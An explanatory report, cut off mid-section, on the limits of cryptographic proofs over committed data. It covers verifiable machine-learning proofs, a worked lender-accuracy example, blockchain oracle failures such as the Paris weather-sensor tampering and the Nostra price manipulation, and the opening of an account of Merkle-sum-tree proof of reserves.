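# The input honesty problem for proofs over committed data and evaluations

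## What a proof over committed data says

The input honesty problem is a limit on what cryptographic proofs can establish about data. The owner of a file can use such a proof to convince an outsider that a stated computation on the file gave a stated result, without showing the file. The proof does not show whether the file records anything real, whether its contents resemble the cases the outsider cares about, or whether the owner left out inconvenient entries. The problem affects cryptocurrency exchanges that prove they hold enough coins to pay their customers, and AI developers that prove a test score. Programmers who feed prices and weather readings to blockchains call a version of it the oracle problem.

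A company that sells access to a machine learning model usually wants to keep the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets) secret, and often it cannot lawfully show its data. Demand for such proofs comes from customers and regulators who still want evidence for the company's claims. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts the available techniques into three tasks. A proof of training links a model to a training procedure and a dataset, a proof of testing links a score to a model and a test set, and a proof of inference links a single output to a model and an input. Proofs for small models now take much less computation than they used to. One system in the survey, zkGPT, proves a run of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds, though it does not yet handle long generated texts.

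### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a short published value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The owner combines the data with a random number, runs both through a one-way function such as a hash, and publishes the result, which may be only 32 bytes long however big the file is. To open the commitment later, the owner reveals the data and the random number, and anyone can redo the calculation and compare the result with the published value.

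*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) requires a commitment scheme to be hiding, meaning that the published value reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same value to two different pieces of data. The random number is needed for hiding because, without it, a rival who suspected what the file contained could hash the guess and check it against the published value.

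A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement about hidden data is true while revealing nothing else about that data. The statement is public, and the private data that makes it true is called the witness. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the toy example of a program that adds two private numbers and publishes the sum. A proof that the program ran and produced 5 shows the verifier that the prover knows two numbers with that sum, but not whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

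The guarantee that matters most here is soundness: a prover cannot get the verifier to accept a false statement, except with negligible probability. Luck and colleagues use a strong form, knowledge soundness, under which a verifier who accepts can conclude that the prover actually holds a witness fitting the statement. (They also list "completeness", meaning that an honest prover always succeeds. It has nothing to do with whether a dataset is complete.)

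To build a proof, engineers first rewrite the computation as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications that outputs zero exactly when every condition in the statement holds. The prover runs a slow proving algorithm on the public and private values. The verifier runs a much faster checking algorithm on only the public values and the proof.

Commitments and proofs work together in a simple way, which Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, describe as an ideal box with two commands. "Commit" stores whatever the prover puts in. "Prove" takes a circuit on which both parties agree, runs it on the stored data, and outputs "true" to both of them if the check passes. The box has no command for finding out where the stored data came from. Tan and colleagues draw the consequence for training: if the input to the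 algorithm is biased, the model will be biased too, even though the prover ran the algorithm correctly. (Their main worry is the random seed, which is also an input and which the prover often gets to choose.)

### The proved statement, written out

Suppose a developer publishes a value *a* as the commitment to a model and a value *b* as the commitment to a dataset, and then claims 95% accuracy. A verifier who accepts the proof can conclude that the prover knows a model *M*, a dataset *D* and two random numbers *r* and *s* for which

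1. Commit(*M*; *r*) = *a*
2. Commit(*D*; *s*) = *b*
3. Accuracy(*M*, *D*) = 95%

Line 2 links *D* to the published value, and line 3 links the score to *D*. No line links *D* to a borrower, a patient or anything else in the world. Luck and colleagues generalize the relation by replacing accuracy with any yes-or-no test of model and data, so it also covers claims about fairness or privacy. In their version, the auditor's test set is public, so the auditor can inspect the test questions, but the training data is private and is whatever the model provider chose to commit to.

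A fourth line cannot establish that *D* is real if it only computes on *D*. Suppose a clerk types in ten thousand true loan outcomes, and someone elsewhere invents a file that happens to match the clerk's digit for digit. Every circuit gives the same answer on both files because they are the same string of bits and differ only in their history. A fourth line can, however, check something extra that came with the data, for example that every record carries a valid digital signature from a credit bureau. Such a signed statement is called an attestation. It helps, but the verifier then has to ask what the bureau's staff checked before signing.

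What the proof assures the verifier therefore depends largely on who picks *D*. In the workflow that Peng and colleagues present as typical, the verifier is a client who outsources work and commits to the relevant data or model before the service provider starts. A client who supplied the data already knows where it came from and needs only assurance that the provider used it. The input honesty problem arises when the prover supplies the data, as a developer does when it proves a score on its own private test set.

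### Genuine, representative and complete

Input honesty has three parts. Data is genuine if it records what its owner claims it records, with no invention or alteration. It is representative if it resembles the cases about which someone wants to draw a conclusion. It is complete if nothing that belongs in it is missing and the computation used nothing else. Each part can fail for training data, for test sets and for prompts (the inputs people give a model in use), as in these cases:

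| | Not genuine | Not representative | Not complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A firm writes its own customer letters and files them as real ones | Adult voices train a speech system for primary schools | A developer also trains on pirated books and leaves them out of the committed list |
| Test set | An employee changes the answer key to match the model's mistakes | The questions resemble textbook exercises, while users bring messy work | The developer removes questions that the model fails |
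| Prompts | A log contains conversations that no user ever had | Testers ask politely, while attackers do not | A concealed instruction steers the model, and the log omits it |

Genuineness is a property of single records, and someone can in principle check it one record at a time. Completeness is a property of the whole list, and checking it requires a rule for what the list should contain, such as "every loan this bank made in 2024". "All the relevant data" is hardly specific enough. Representativeness depends on both the list and its use, so the same file can be fine for judging a model in Lisbon and useless for judging it in Lagos.

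Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) already sets similar conditions for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. It requires training, validation and testing datasets to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", judged by the system's intended purpose. Of the three conditions, representativeness and completeness appear in softened form. Genuineness is not named, although freedom from errors comes close, and the article separately requires providers to have governance practices that cover how they collected the data and where it originated. Article 10 does not cover prompts, but Article 26 makes organisations that deploy a high-risk system responsible for the relevance and representativeness of the input data they control.

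Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 10 would apply to credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The three-line proof above would not satisfy Article 10, because it doesn't address any of the data qualities the article lists. A provider would need separate evidence about the dataset.

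### A lender proves 95% accuracy

Suppose a lender uses a model to predict which applicants will repay, and wants to satisfy a regulator without showing its customers' records. It has 12,000 past loans with known outcomes. Before the lender commits to anything, an employee removes 2,000 loans that are hard to predict, mostly to borrowers with irregular incomes or short credit histories. The model would have got 600 of those right, and it gets 9,500 of the remaining 10,000 right.

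The lender commits to the model and to the 10,000 records, and proves that the model is 95% accurate on them. The regulator's software correctly accepts the proof, because all three lines of the statement are true. But over all 12,000 loans, the model is right 10,100 times, or 84.2%. The regulator therefore believes the error rate is 5% when borrowers face one of nearly 16%.

Knowing the total number of loans would have helped the regulator a great deal. If the lender's accounts showed 12,000 loans, the regulator could work out that the model's true accuracy lies between 79.2% (if the model fails on every missing record) and 95.8% (if it succeeds on every one). That range is wide, but the regulator would at least know that 2,000 loans were unaccounted for. Without the count, the regulator has no useful lower bound. If the lender had dropped 9,000 failures, the same proof of 95% would still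 be valid, even though the model would be right only half the time.

Suppose instead that only 2,000 of the committed records are real, and that the model gets 1,500 of them right, or 75%. To reach 10,000 records, an employee makes up 8,000 applicants, runs the model on each, and records the model's prediction as the loan's outcome. The model is therefore right on all 8,000, which brings its total to 9,500 out of 10,000, and the proof still verifies. The lender could even have invented all 10,000 applicants and flipped 500 of the outcomes to avoid a suspiciously perfect score.

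Records from the wrong population can produce the same effect without any forgery. Suppose all 10,000 records are real and none are missing from the lender's files for the period. The model is right on 98% of the 9,000 records for salaried borrowers and 68% of the 1,000 for self-employed borrowers, which makes 8,820 plus 680, again 9,500. If the lender then uses the model in a market where 60% of applicants are self-employed, the same rates give an overall accuracy of 80%. Even a scrupulous lender can have this problem, because it learns whether people repay only from those it lent to. Its file leaves out the applicants it turned away, who are part of the population the model has to assess.

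The verifier cannot tell the three versions apart, because in each case it sees two short commitments, a figure of 95% and a valid proof. Each version takes different evidence to detect. An investigator who writes to an invented borrower will get no reply. A dropped loan leaves no trace in the committed file, so an investigator needs some other list on which it appears. To discover that the population is wrong, the regulator has to know who will apply for loans next year, which past records cannot completely establish.

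### What researchers assume about the data

Technical papers mostly handle the gap through word choice or an explicit assumption. Peng and colleagues define each kind of proof relative to a "declared" test set or "committed" training data. When they call a prediction or a trained model genuine, they mean that the stated computation produced it.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) state the assumption clearly in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*. They want to certify that a model will do well on data it has not seen. Since that data is unknown, they measure a stand-in. They move the model's parameters through a series of small steps, each based on a random batch of the training data, and record how sharply the training loss (the model's error on its training data) changes. A model whose loss stays steady tends to generalise better. For VGG-11, an image-recognition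 network, proving this quantity takes about 89 minutes, against an estimated 118,671 hours for proving the whole training run.

The saving is enormous, but it depends on the training set being authentic. Where the verifier and the developer distrust each other, Tan and colleagues assume that the committed dataset "is authenticated, so the prover cannot arbitrarily craft, replace, or modify" it. Their threat model, the list of attacks the proof is meant to resist, excludes attacks by a developer who can forge the dataset. They note that earlier work on proofs of training makes the same assumption, and that authenticity can come from external authentication, trusted data sources or additional proofs.

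This division of labour is reasonable, and they rightly state it openly, but it assumes a lot. The protection depends on what the authentication covers. If a credit bureau signs each loan record separately, the lender cannot invent a borrower, but it can still leave out 2,000 properly signed records and commit to the rest. If the bureau signs the list as a whole, the lender cannot omit records either. Neither kind of signature shows whether these borrowers resemble next year's applicants.

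Luck and colleagues assume instead that the model provider may submit any parameters and any data, including training data written to pass the audit, and they construct attacks that exploit this freedom. They object that the guarantees of the earlier cryptographic work cover only the data used in the audit, while the people who rely on an audit care about how the model behaves afterwards. They do not consider that earlier work technically broken.

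### False inputs and broken proofs

A false input is a different fault from a broken proof, in which a false statement gets past the verifier. Two cases from 2026 show how proofs break. Google's Quantum AI group had published a zero-knowledge proof that it knew a secret quantum circuit for one step of an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, and that the circuit stayed within certain size limits. In April the security firm Trail of Bits fed Google's checking program a malformed circuit. One bug let almost six million demanding operations, called Toffoli gates, go uncounted. Another let the circuit erase quantum bits in a way that the rules of quantum computing forbid. Google's unpatched verifier accepted a proof that the circuit had zero Toffoli gates and fewer quantum bits than Google's own. The fault was in the program, which Google has since patched, and Google's scientific claims stand.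 The second case concerns the underlying mathematics. In December 2026, as Molly White reported, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, warned that BN254, an elliptic curve on which many zero-knowledge proofs rest, "should now be treated as insecure". They did not explain the weakness or what an attack would cost. Justin Drake, who works on Ethereum, saw a "material chance" that a single forged proof could empty Tornado Cash, a privacy service that then held about $491 million and whose code nobody can change. A day before the warning, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased AI models had helped to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Engineers can respond to faults like these by correcting the program or moving to different mathematics, but neither repair would have stopped the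 lender, who proved nothing untrue. The rest of this report assumes that the proofs are sound.

### What a commitment adds

The lender's commitment is still useful because it prevents the lender from replacing the dishonest file. Suppose that a year later a former employee gives the regulator the full loan ledger, which has 12,000 records. The regulator orders the lender to open *b*. Because the commitment is binding, the lender can open it only to the original file of 10,000 records, and the mismatch is evidence that the lender left records out. Without the commitment, the lender could have assembled a fuller file afterwards and blamed the 95% score on a clerical error, and the regulator could not have shown which data produced that score.

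The regulator also doesn't have to wait for a leak. If the lender's commitment lets it open records one at a time, the regulator can pick some at random and write to the borrowers. If 5% of the records are invented, 60 random picks will include at least one invented record about 95% of the time. The lender cannot swap in a better record after learning which ones the regulator picked.

Sampling loans from the committed file will never reveal one that was left out, though. To find omissions, the regulator has to sample loans from the ledger and ask the lender to show each one in the file. If one loan in six is missing from the file, a random sample of 20 will include at least one missing loan more than 97% of the time.

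A commitment can help catch a lender that falsified its data, but it fixes the data only from the moment of publication. The lender may have tried a dozen versions of the file before choosing which one to commit to. Both kinds of check also depend on things outside the proof: borrowers whom the regulator can reach, a ledger that the lender did not write for the occasion, and a legal power to make the lender open the file.

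## Price and weather data on blockchains: the oracle problem

Blockchain programmers ran into the input honesty problem more than a decade ago, and their users have since lost a lot of money because of it. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers, called nodes, copy and extend under common rules. Some blockchains also store programs, called smart contracts, that hold money and pay it out under set conditions. Suppose a contract pays a trader $100 if the temperature in Paris reaches 22°C today. Every node can check that the trader placed the bet, that the contract holds the money and that its arithmetic is right, but no node can measure the temperature.

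The contract also cannot look up the temperature on a website. Nodes reach agreement by each running the same computation and getting the same result. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, points out that an outside website can return different answers at different times. One node might get 17°C and another might get 22°C twelve minutes later, so they would disagree about who should be paid.

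An oracle writes a single number into the blockchain, so that every node reads the same one. If it reports 22°C for Paris, the nodes can agree on what it reported, but they still have no evidence that the temperature there was 22°C. Caldarelli (2022), in *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for Blockchain-Based Business Applications*, describes the oracle's role as a privilege, because ordinary transactions have to pass the network's consensus rules, while an oracle can insert arbitrary data without anyone else confirming it.

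The word "oracle" goes back at least to 2011, when Mike Hearn, an early Bitcoin developer, wrote that "Bitcoin nodes cannot measure arbitrary conditions" and would have to rely on an "oracle". *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (Caldarelli, 2025) recounts that some early Bitcoin developers regarded outside data as "cheating", and that Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, was also sceptical. Who first used the phrase "oracle problem" is unclear. The problem became pressing after 2015 with Ethereum, a blockchain that runs general-purpose programs, because investors were funding applications that needed outside data and developers used whatever oracles they could get. Caldarelli defines the problem as the contradiction of relying on an oracle, which is a trusted intermediary, in a system meant to remove the need for trusted intermediaries.

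### From the sensor to the payout

A temperature or a price usually goes through four steps before a contract acts on it, and each step can fail in its own way:

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A sensor measures the air, or buyers and sellers set a price | Someone heats the sensor, or makes a few trades that move the price |
| Relay | A computer fetches the figure and sends it to the blockchain | An intruder substitutes another figure, or the computer sends an old one |
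| Aggregation | A program combines several reports into one | The reports share a source, or too few of them are honest |
| Contract | The contract checks the report and pays out | The check has a bug, or the programmer chose the wrong figure to check |

An honest, well-programmed oracle will deliver a false figure if someone has tampered with the source, and a corrupt or faulty oracle can alter a true figure before it reaches the contract. In both cases, the contract calculates correctly on the figure it receives, as the lender's proof did in the previous section. In 2026, attackers or suspected attackers targeted several of these steps.

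### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

Polymarket is a platform where people bet on real-world events, including the highest temperature in Paris on a given day. Until April 2026 it settled the Paris bets on readings from a weather station that Météo-France, the French national weather service, ran at Charles de Gaulle airport. Euronews (2026) reported that the bets depended on a single sensor near the airport's perimeter.

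On 6 April, after an afternoon at around 18°C, the temperature reading jumped to 22°C at about 7 p.m. and then fell back. It happened again on 15 April. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and started to fall before it jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in twelve minutes. Humidity fell sharply at about the same time, as relative humidity does when air is heated.

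Bets for the two days came to roughly $1.4 million, and each day drew more than double the usual volume for Paris. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report that one user won $14,000 on 6 April and one user won $20,000 on 15 April. Euronews gave almost €30,000 for the earlier date. For the second bet, NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that an anonymous trader staked $119 and made a profit of $21,398, about 180 times the stake. The stake was 20 times the trader's typical wager, and the trader later deleted the account.

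Nobody has publicly established how the sensor came to read 22°C. Users of online forums suggested a battery-powered hairdryer or a lighter. Météo-France inspected the station and complained to the airport police of tampering with an automated data processing system. It told DL News that the complaint rested on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as on the data. On 4 May the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation and gave it to OFAC, the French police office for cybercrime. On 16 July ANJ, the French gambling regulator, ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket as an unauthorised gambling site, with the weather bets among its concerns. ANJ's notice the next day, *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), still said only that sensors "may have been hacked", and named no suspect. Dawson's *Polymarket challenges French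 gambling regulator’s blocking action* (2026) reported in August that Polymarket had filed a petition against the block.

People noticed the false reading because they could compare it with other evidence. An analysis by the French firm Bubblemaps found that no other weather station in the area had recorded the spike. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the anomaly to Météo-France, was watching the station because Hallali's company certifies data for insurance policies that pay out automatically when a reading crosses a threshold. Cryptography would not have helped much, because if the sensor had signed every reading with a secret key, its signature on 21.9°C would still have been valid.

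From 19 April Polymarket used a station at another airport, Paris-Le Bourget. That change may make tampering less convenient, but the bets still depend on one station. In August its rival Kalshi agreed to use data from The Weather Company to verify some of its weather markets, which Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co. on Markets That Are Nearly*, presented as much harder to trade on with inside information. Tampering is a different risk, because someone who heats a sensor with a hairdryer does not need to know the weather in advance. Protection against tampering depends on how many instruments contribute to The Weather Company's figure and how easily someone could reach them.

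### A price made in an empty market

Price data comes from markets, which anyone with money can influence by trading. Nostra, a lending service on the Starknet blockchain, let customers borrow cryptocurrency against deposits of other tokens. Its contracts set each customer's borrowing limit using the prices of those tokens, which included Nostra's own token, NSTR. On 17 September 2026 Nostra disclosed that someone had used a manipulated NSTR price to borrow about $3.5 million.

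Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) pieces together the attack from the work of several security firms and researchers. Much crypto trading takes place in pools, which are pots of two tokens where anyone can swap one for the other at a price that depends on how much of each the pot holds. In a nearly empty pool, a small purchase moves the price a long way. The attacker

1. created a new pool for NSTR and a bitcoin-linked token, and deposited about 1.5 of the bitcoin-linked tokens at a price far from the market's;
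2. apparently thereby led GeckoTerminal, a website that tracks prices, to take the new pool as a reference for NSTR;
3. made a small purchase in the pool, which sent its quoted price from a fraction of a cent to just over $99;
4. borrowed against NSTR after Pragma, Nostra's oracle provider, had blended this quote with an accurate one.

According to one independent reconstruction, the blended price was about 8,306 times the real one, and the NSTR behind the loan was worth about $421. The loan was more than six times the estimated value of all the NSTR in circulation, about $550,000. A contract that compared the loan with that total could have refused it, since even all the NSTR in circulation would not have been enough to secure it.

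Nostra had some warning. In March 2025 it had suspended borrowing against two other tokens because its oracle overstated their value about threefold, and it admitted then that it had no fallback source. Pragma says it had also told Nostra that the NSTR feed was high-risk.

In the terms of this report, the $99 quote was genuine, since someone did trade at that price, but it was grossly unrepresentative of what a lender could get by selling NSTR. If someone did heat the Paris sensor, its reading was not genuine, because it was supposed to record the temperature of the outside air. Checking that a trade took place would not have saved Nostra, which needed to know how much NSTR people could sell at that price.

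### False reports on the way to the contract

Ostium, a trading platform on the Arbitrum network, runs on contracts that take prices from data feeds outside the blockchain. In July 2026 an attacker got into the off-chain systems that supply those prices, passed off illegitimate price reports as valid, and rapidly opened and closed large positions to make artificial profits. The attacker did not need to move any market to do this. SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026) reports that the $23.75 million came out of a vault funded by the platform's liquidity providers, the investors whose money backs its trades. Customers' collateral was in separate contracts and was not directly affected. As of 21 July, trading was still suspended and Ostium had not published its analysis of how the attacker did it.

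Taking prices from more exchanges would not have protected Ostium, because the attacker corrupted the reports after the prices were collected. A contract that checks a report's credentials depends on whoever controls those credentials. Ostium's contracts had no separate source of market prices to check reports against, so they could not detect a false report that looked valid.

The July 2026 incident at Bonzo Lend, a lending service on the Hedera network, was different because the on-chain check itself was flawed, which makes it more like the bugs that Trail of Bits found in Google's proof checker. A programmer can fix such a flaw, but no change to Polymarket's contracts would have detected a hairdryer next to a thermometer.

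According to Kota, users of decentralised finance (lending and trading services that run on blockchains) lost over $400 million in 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022 alone.

### Sealing the relay

Oracle designers have tried three main remedies. The earliest protects data on its way from the source to the contract. Caldarelli's 2025 paper describes Oraclize, an early service that used secure hardware and cryptographic proofs to show that its data came from a stated source and that nobody had altered it on the way. Town Crier, which researchers at Cornell University and elsewhere introduced in 2016, takes a similar approach. Its program runs inside an enclave, a sealed area of a processor where even the computer's owner should be unable to interfere with it. The program opens an encrypted connection to a website, extracts the figure a contract has requested, and signs it with a key that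 never leaves the enclave. The contract checks the signature before using the figure.

This improves on a relay that can submit any value. Such a system could block an intruder from substituting a price between the source and the contract, provided that the enclave stays secure. It also depends on the chip's maker having built the hardware properly, the key not having been extracted by attackers, and the website being accurate. Caldarelli notes that a proof can show that nobody altered the data during delivery, but not that the data was truthful. Town Crier would have delivered the 21.9°C reading from Charles de Gaulle with a valid signature even if the reading was false.

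Some providers remove the relay, so there is no intermediary to corrupt. API3, another oracle company, supplies software that lets a data owner publish directly to a blockchain. The contract still depends on that one owner's honesty and competence, and many owners of useful data have no interest in serving blockchains.

### The median of many reporters

A contract can also collect answers from several reporters and use the median. Orisi, an early Bitcoin project, had several reporters. Chainlink, which now dominates the market, uses committees of separately operated nodes. The method works best for structured facts such as prices, temperatures and sports scores.

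Suppose seven reporters each have their own thermometer in Paris. Four of them are honest and report 17.8, 18.0, 18.1 and 18.3°C. The other three have bet on a heatwave and report 40°C. The average of the seven reports is about 27.5°C, which is absurd. The median is the fourth value when the reports are put in order:

17.8, 18.0, 18.1, **18.3**, 40, 40, 40

So the contract receives 18.3°C, a value that an honest reporter gave. Three liars can never push the median above the highest honest reading, because at least four of the seven reports would have to be above it. The same argument applies at the bottom of the range. In general, with 2*f* + 1 reporters, the median stays within the range of honest reports as long as no more than *f* reporters lie.

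The liars still have some influence within that range. If they report 40°C, the median is 18.3°C, and if they report 0°C, it is 17.8°C. Half a degree hardly matters for most purposes, but if a bet pays out at 18.2°C or above, the three liars can decide who wins. The median is therefore safer for a loan, where a slightly wrong price has a slight effect, than for an all-or-nothing bet near a threshold.

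A median also needs at least three quotes to protect against a false one. The median of two quotes is their midpoint, which one false quote can move arbitrarily far. The published figures for Nostra are consistent with a median of two quotes. If the real price of NSTR was about 0.6 cents, the midpoint between that and $99 is about $49.50, or roughly 8,250 times the real price, close to the reported factor of 8,306. With a second accurate quote, the median of the three would have stayed near 0.6 cents.

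Some services also average prices over time, so that a brief spike counts for less. This helps against moderate distortions, but an extreme enough false price still distorts the average. If NSTR had been quoted at $49.50 for ten minutes and at 0.6 cents for the rest of the day, its 24-hour average would have been about 35 cents, almost 60 times too high. Dropping outliers works better in that case, but Caldarelli cautions that an outlier is not necessarily wrong. A real crash also looks like an outlier at first, and a lender that ignores it will lend too much.

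All of this depends on the reporters being independent. Suppose each reporter has an independent 10% chance of being corrupted. The probability that four or more of the seven are corrupted is about 0.27%. Now suppose all seven read the same thermometer, and there is a 10% chance that someone tampers with it. If someone heats it to 21.9°C, seven honest people report 21.9°C, and that becomes the median. The probability of a false median is therefore 10%, the same as with one reporter.

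A partial overlap in data sources can be nearly as bad as a complete one. If four of the seven reporters buy their data from the same company, a mistake at that company can set the median even if the other three have accurate thermometers. A user cannot tell from seven signatures on a blockchain how many separate measurements were made, and so has to find out where each reporter gets its data.

### Stakes and dispute votes

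Reporters can also collude, and one person can pretend to be many reporters. Designers responded by making reporters risk money. Truthcoin, proposed in 2014, was an early system of this kind, and UMA, which Polymarket uses to settle bets, is now a prominent one.

UMA's system accepts a proposed answer unless somebody disputes it. After the event, a person proposes an outcome and puts down a bond, a deposit they can lose if the answer is wrong. Others then have between two hours and two days to dispute it. Kota reports that people dispute only about 1.5% of proposals, so most settlements are quick and cheap. The dispute rate would also be low if few people checked the answers. If there is a dispute, holders of UMA's token vote over the next 48 to 96 hours. Each voter first publishes a commitment to a vote and reveals the vote later, so that voters cannot copy one another. Voters on the wrong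 side lose some of their tokens.

The design assumes that somebody is watching during the dispute window, that voters can find out what happened, and that buying enough tokens to control the vote would cost more than an attacker could win. The last assumption is hard to guarantee, because the amount at stake depends on how much people bet, while the cost of an attack depends on the price of the token. Polymarket handled over $33 billion of trading in 2025. Penalising voters on the wrong side is also circular, because the vote count determines which side is wrong. A voter who expects the majority to be mistaken therefore has a financial reason to vote with it.

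A Polymarket contract from March 2025 shows how this can go wrong. Traders had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. UMA's voters settled the contract as "yes" in March, although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. One large token holder reportedly cast about five million tokens from three accounts, around a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused to give refunds. Part of the problem was that people could disagree about what counted as agreeing, and a vote among token holders is a poor way to settle that when some of them may have bet on the outcome.

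A dispute would probably not have helped with the Paris thermometer either. If a contract pays according to what the airport station recorded, voters must decide only what it recorded, which was about 22°C. They could correct for tampering only if the contract's rules let them look beyond the official reading.

### Where oracles are good enough

Despite these failures, oracles work well enough for a great deal of business. Chainlink has supported more than $25 trillion in transactions, by Kota's figures, and its feeds secure nearly $100 billion in decentralised finance. Caldarelli argues that no technique can solve the oracle problem as a whole, but accepts that particular solutions can be reliable enough for particular uses. Arguably, nobody needs certainty about the price of bitcoin, because it trades on many separately owned exchanges. To shift the median, an attacker would have to move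 prices on most of them at once, while other traders made money by pushing the prices back.

I think this reply is right about bitcoin, and it gives three conditions to look for elsewhere: many sources, independence between them, and a market liquid enough to make distortion expensive. NSTR's market was far too illiquid to meet the third condition. The Paris bets did not use many sources, although other stations nearby could have provided a cross-check. Private datasets and AI evaluations mostly meet these conditions less well than either NSTR or the Paris bets did.

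The lender with 12,000 past loans may be the only source for the full list, even though a single loan may have several sources, such as the borrower, a credit bureau and a tax office. If the lender gives seven auditors the same file of 10,000 loans, all seven will calculate an accuracy of 95%, and their agreement will be no stronger evidence than one auditor's calculation. The file also lacks anything like a liquid market. When someone misprices bitcoin, other traders can profit by correcting the price, but nobody earns anything by restoring a missing loan to a lender's private file.

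Public benchmarks allow some of the cross-checking used for price and weather data. If seven laboratories can each run the same model on a published set of questions, the median of their scores protects against up to three careless or dishonest laboratories. It doesn't protect against errors in the answer key or questions that leaked into the model's training data, because these would affect all seven scores. If only the developer can run a private test set, no one else can check the score by repeating the test.

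Using several AI models as reporters improved accuracy by only one percentage point over the best single model when Kota tested this on 1,189 Kalshi questions whose outcomes were already known. Three models from different companies, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, each received the same retrieved documents and decided whether the event had happened. The best single model was right 82.42% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.43% of the time. For comparison, a majority vote of three fully independent judges, each right 80% of the time, would be right in almost 90% of cases.

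The models gained so little because they tended to get the same questions wrong. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.529 to 0.689, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means identical errors. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, because some models gave up correct answers for wrong ones that others argued confidently. These models are weak by current standards, and Kota deliberately gave them the same documents to compare their reasoning, which probably accounts for some of the correlation. But better models would also be misled by a false document if they all relied on it.

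Disagreement between the models was still useful. All three agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.87% of those. Kota proposes sending the remaining questions to people. An auditor could similarly use several models to find the records that most need a human check, but would miss false records that every model labels as true.

Oracles are even less suited to checking whether data is representative. Seven thermometers in Paris measure roughly the same thing, so taking their median makes sense. But seven reporters can't measure today whether a file resembles next year's borrowers. They could offer forecasts, and the median would discard the wildest ones, but the reporters could easily share a mistaken view of next year's economy.

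A single source is more trustworthy if it has authority over the fact and little reason to lie. MIT's signature on a digital degree certificate is strong evidence because MIT decides who has an MIT degree. A developer's signature on its own test data is much weaker evidence because the developer benefits from a high score.

Caldarelli's 2022 paper describes a dairy cooperative in northern Italy that wanted to use a blockchain to show customers that its cheese was authentic. The cooperative controlled the data about its own products, so customers had no particular reason to believe what it uploaded. It therefore registered only products that already carried a certificate of origin from the D.O.P. authority, a long-established body that it did not control. An IT consultant then checked and uploaded the data. This gives customers decent evidence about the cheeses on the blockchain, as long as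 they trust the certifier and the label is on the right cheese. But the cooperative still chose which records to hand over, and Caldarelli thinks a company is unlikely to voluntarily upload a provenance problem that could hurt its image.

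## Proof of reserves: a correct total over an incomplete list

A cryptocurrency exchange has the same freedom as the dairy cooperative, because it alone writes the list of what it owes. An exchange trades and stores coins for its customers. It usually pools the coins in a few large accounts and keeps a private database of how much belongs to each person. If thieves or managers take some of the coins, the exchange can keep paying withdrawals until too many customers ask for their coins at once. Mt. Gox, once the largest exchange, collapsed in 2014 after losing more than $450 million of customers' assets, and FTX collapsed in 2022.

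Many exchanges now publish a "proof of reserves" to show that they could repay all their customers. A full version compares what the exchange holds with what it owes its customers. The holdings are fairly easy to show, because anyone can look up the balance of a blockchain address, and the exchange can prove it controls the address by signing a message with the address's secret key. *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) recounts that Mt. Gox answered sceptical customers in 2011 by moving about 420,000 bitcoins in a single transaction. The transfer did not show how much Mt. Gox owed, because its debts appeared only in its own records.

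### A tree with four accounts

Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, proposed the first cryptographic proof of an exchange's debts. It uses a Merkle sum tree, which condenses a list of balances into one total and one hash. Suppose an exchange owes Ana 5 bitcoins, Ben 3, Chloe 8 and Dev 4.

1. For each customer, the exchange hashes the balance together with the customer's ID and a fresh random number. This hash and the balance make up the customer's leaf.
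2. The exchange joins the leaves in pairs. Each new node carries the sum of the two balances below it, and a hash of both balances and both hashes.
3. It joins the two nodes in the same way to make the root, and publishes it. The root shows the total debt, and its hash is a commitment to the whole list.

```
                 Root: 20
               /          \
         Left: 8          Right: 12
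         /     \          /       \
     Ana: 5  Ben: 3   Chloe: 8   Dev: 4
```

To check her leaf, Chloe needs her random number, Dev's leaf (without the name) and the left-hand node. She hashes her balance of 8, combines it with Dev's 4 to get the right-hand node, and combines that with the left-hand node, which totals 8, to get a root with a total of 20. If her root matches the published one, the total includes her 8 bitcoins. In a tree with a million accounts, she would need only about 20 nodes.

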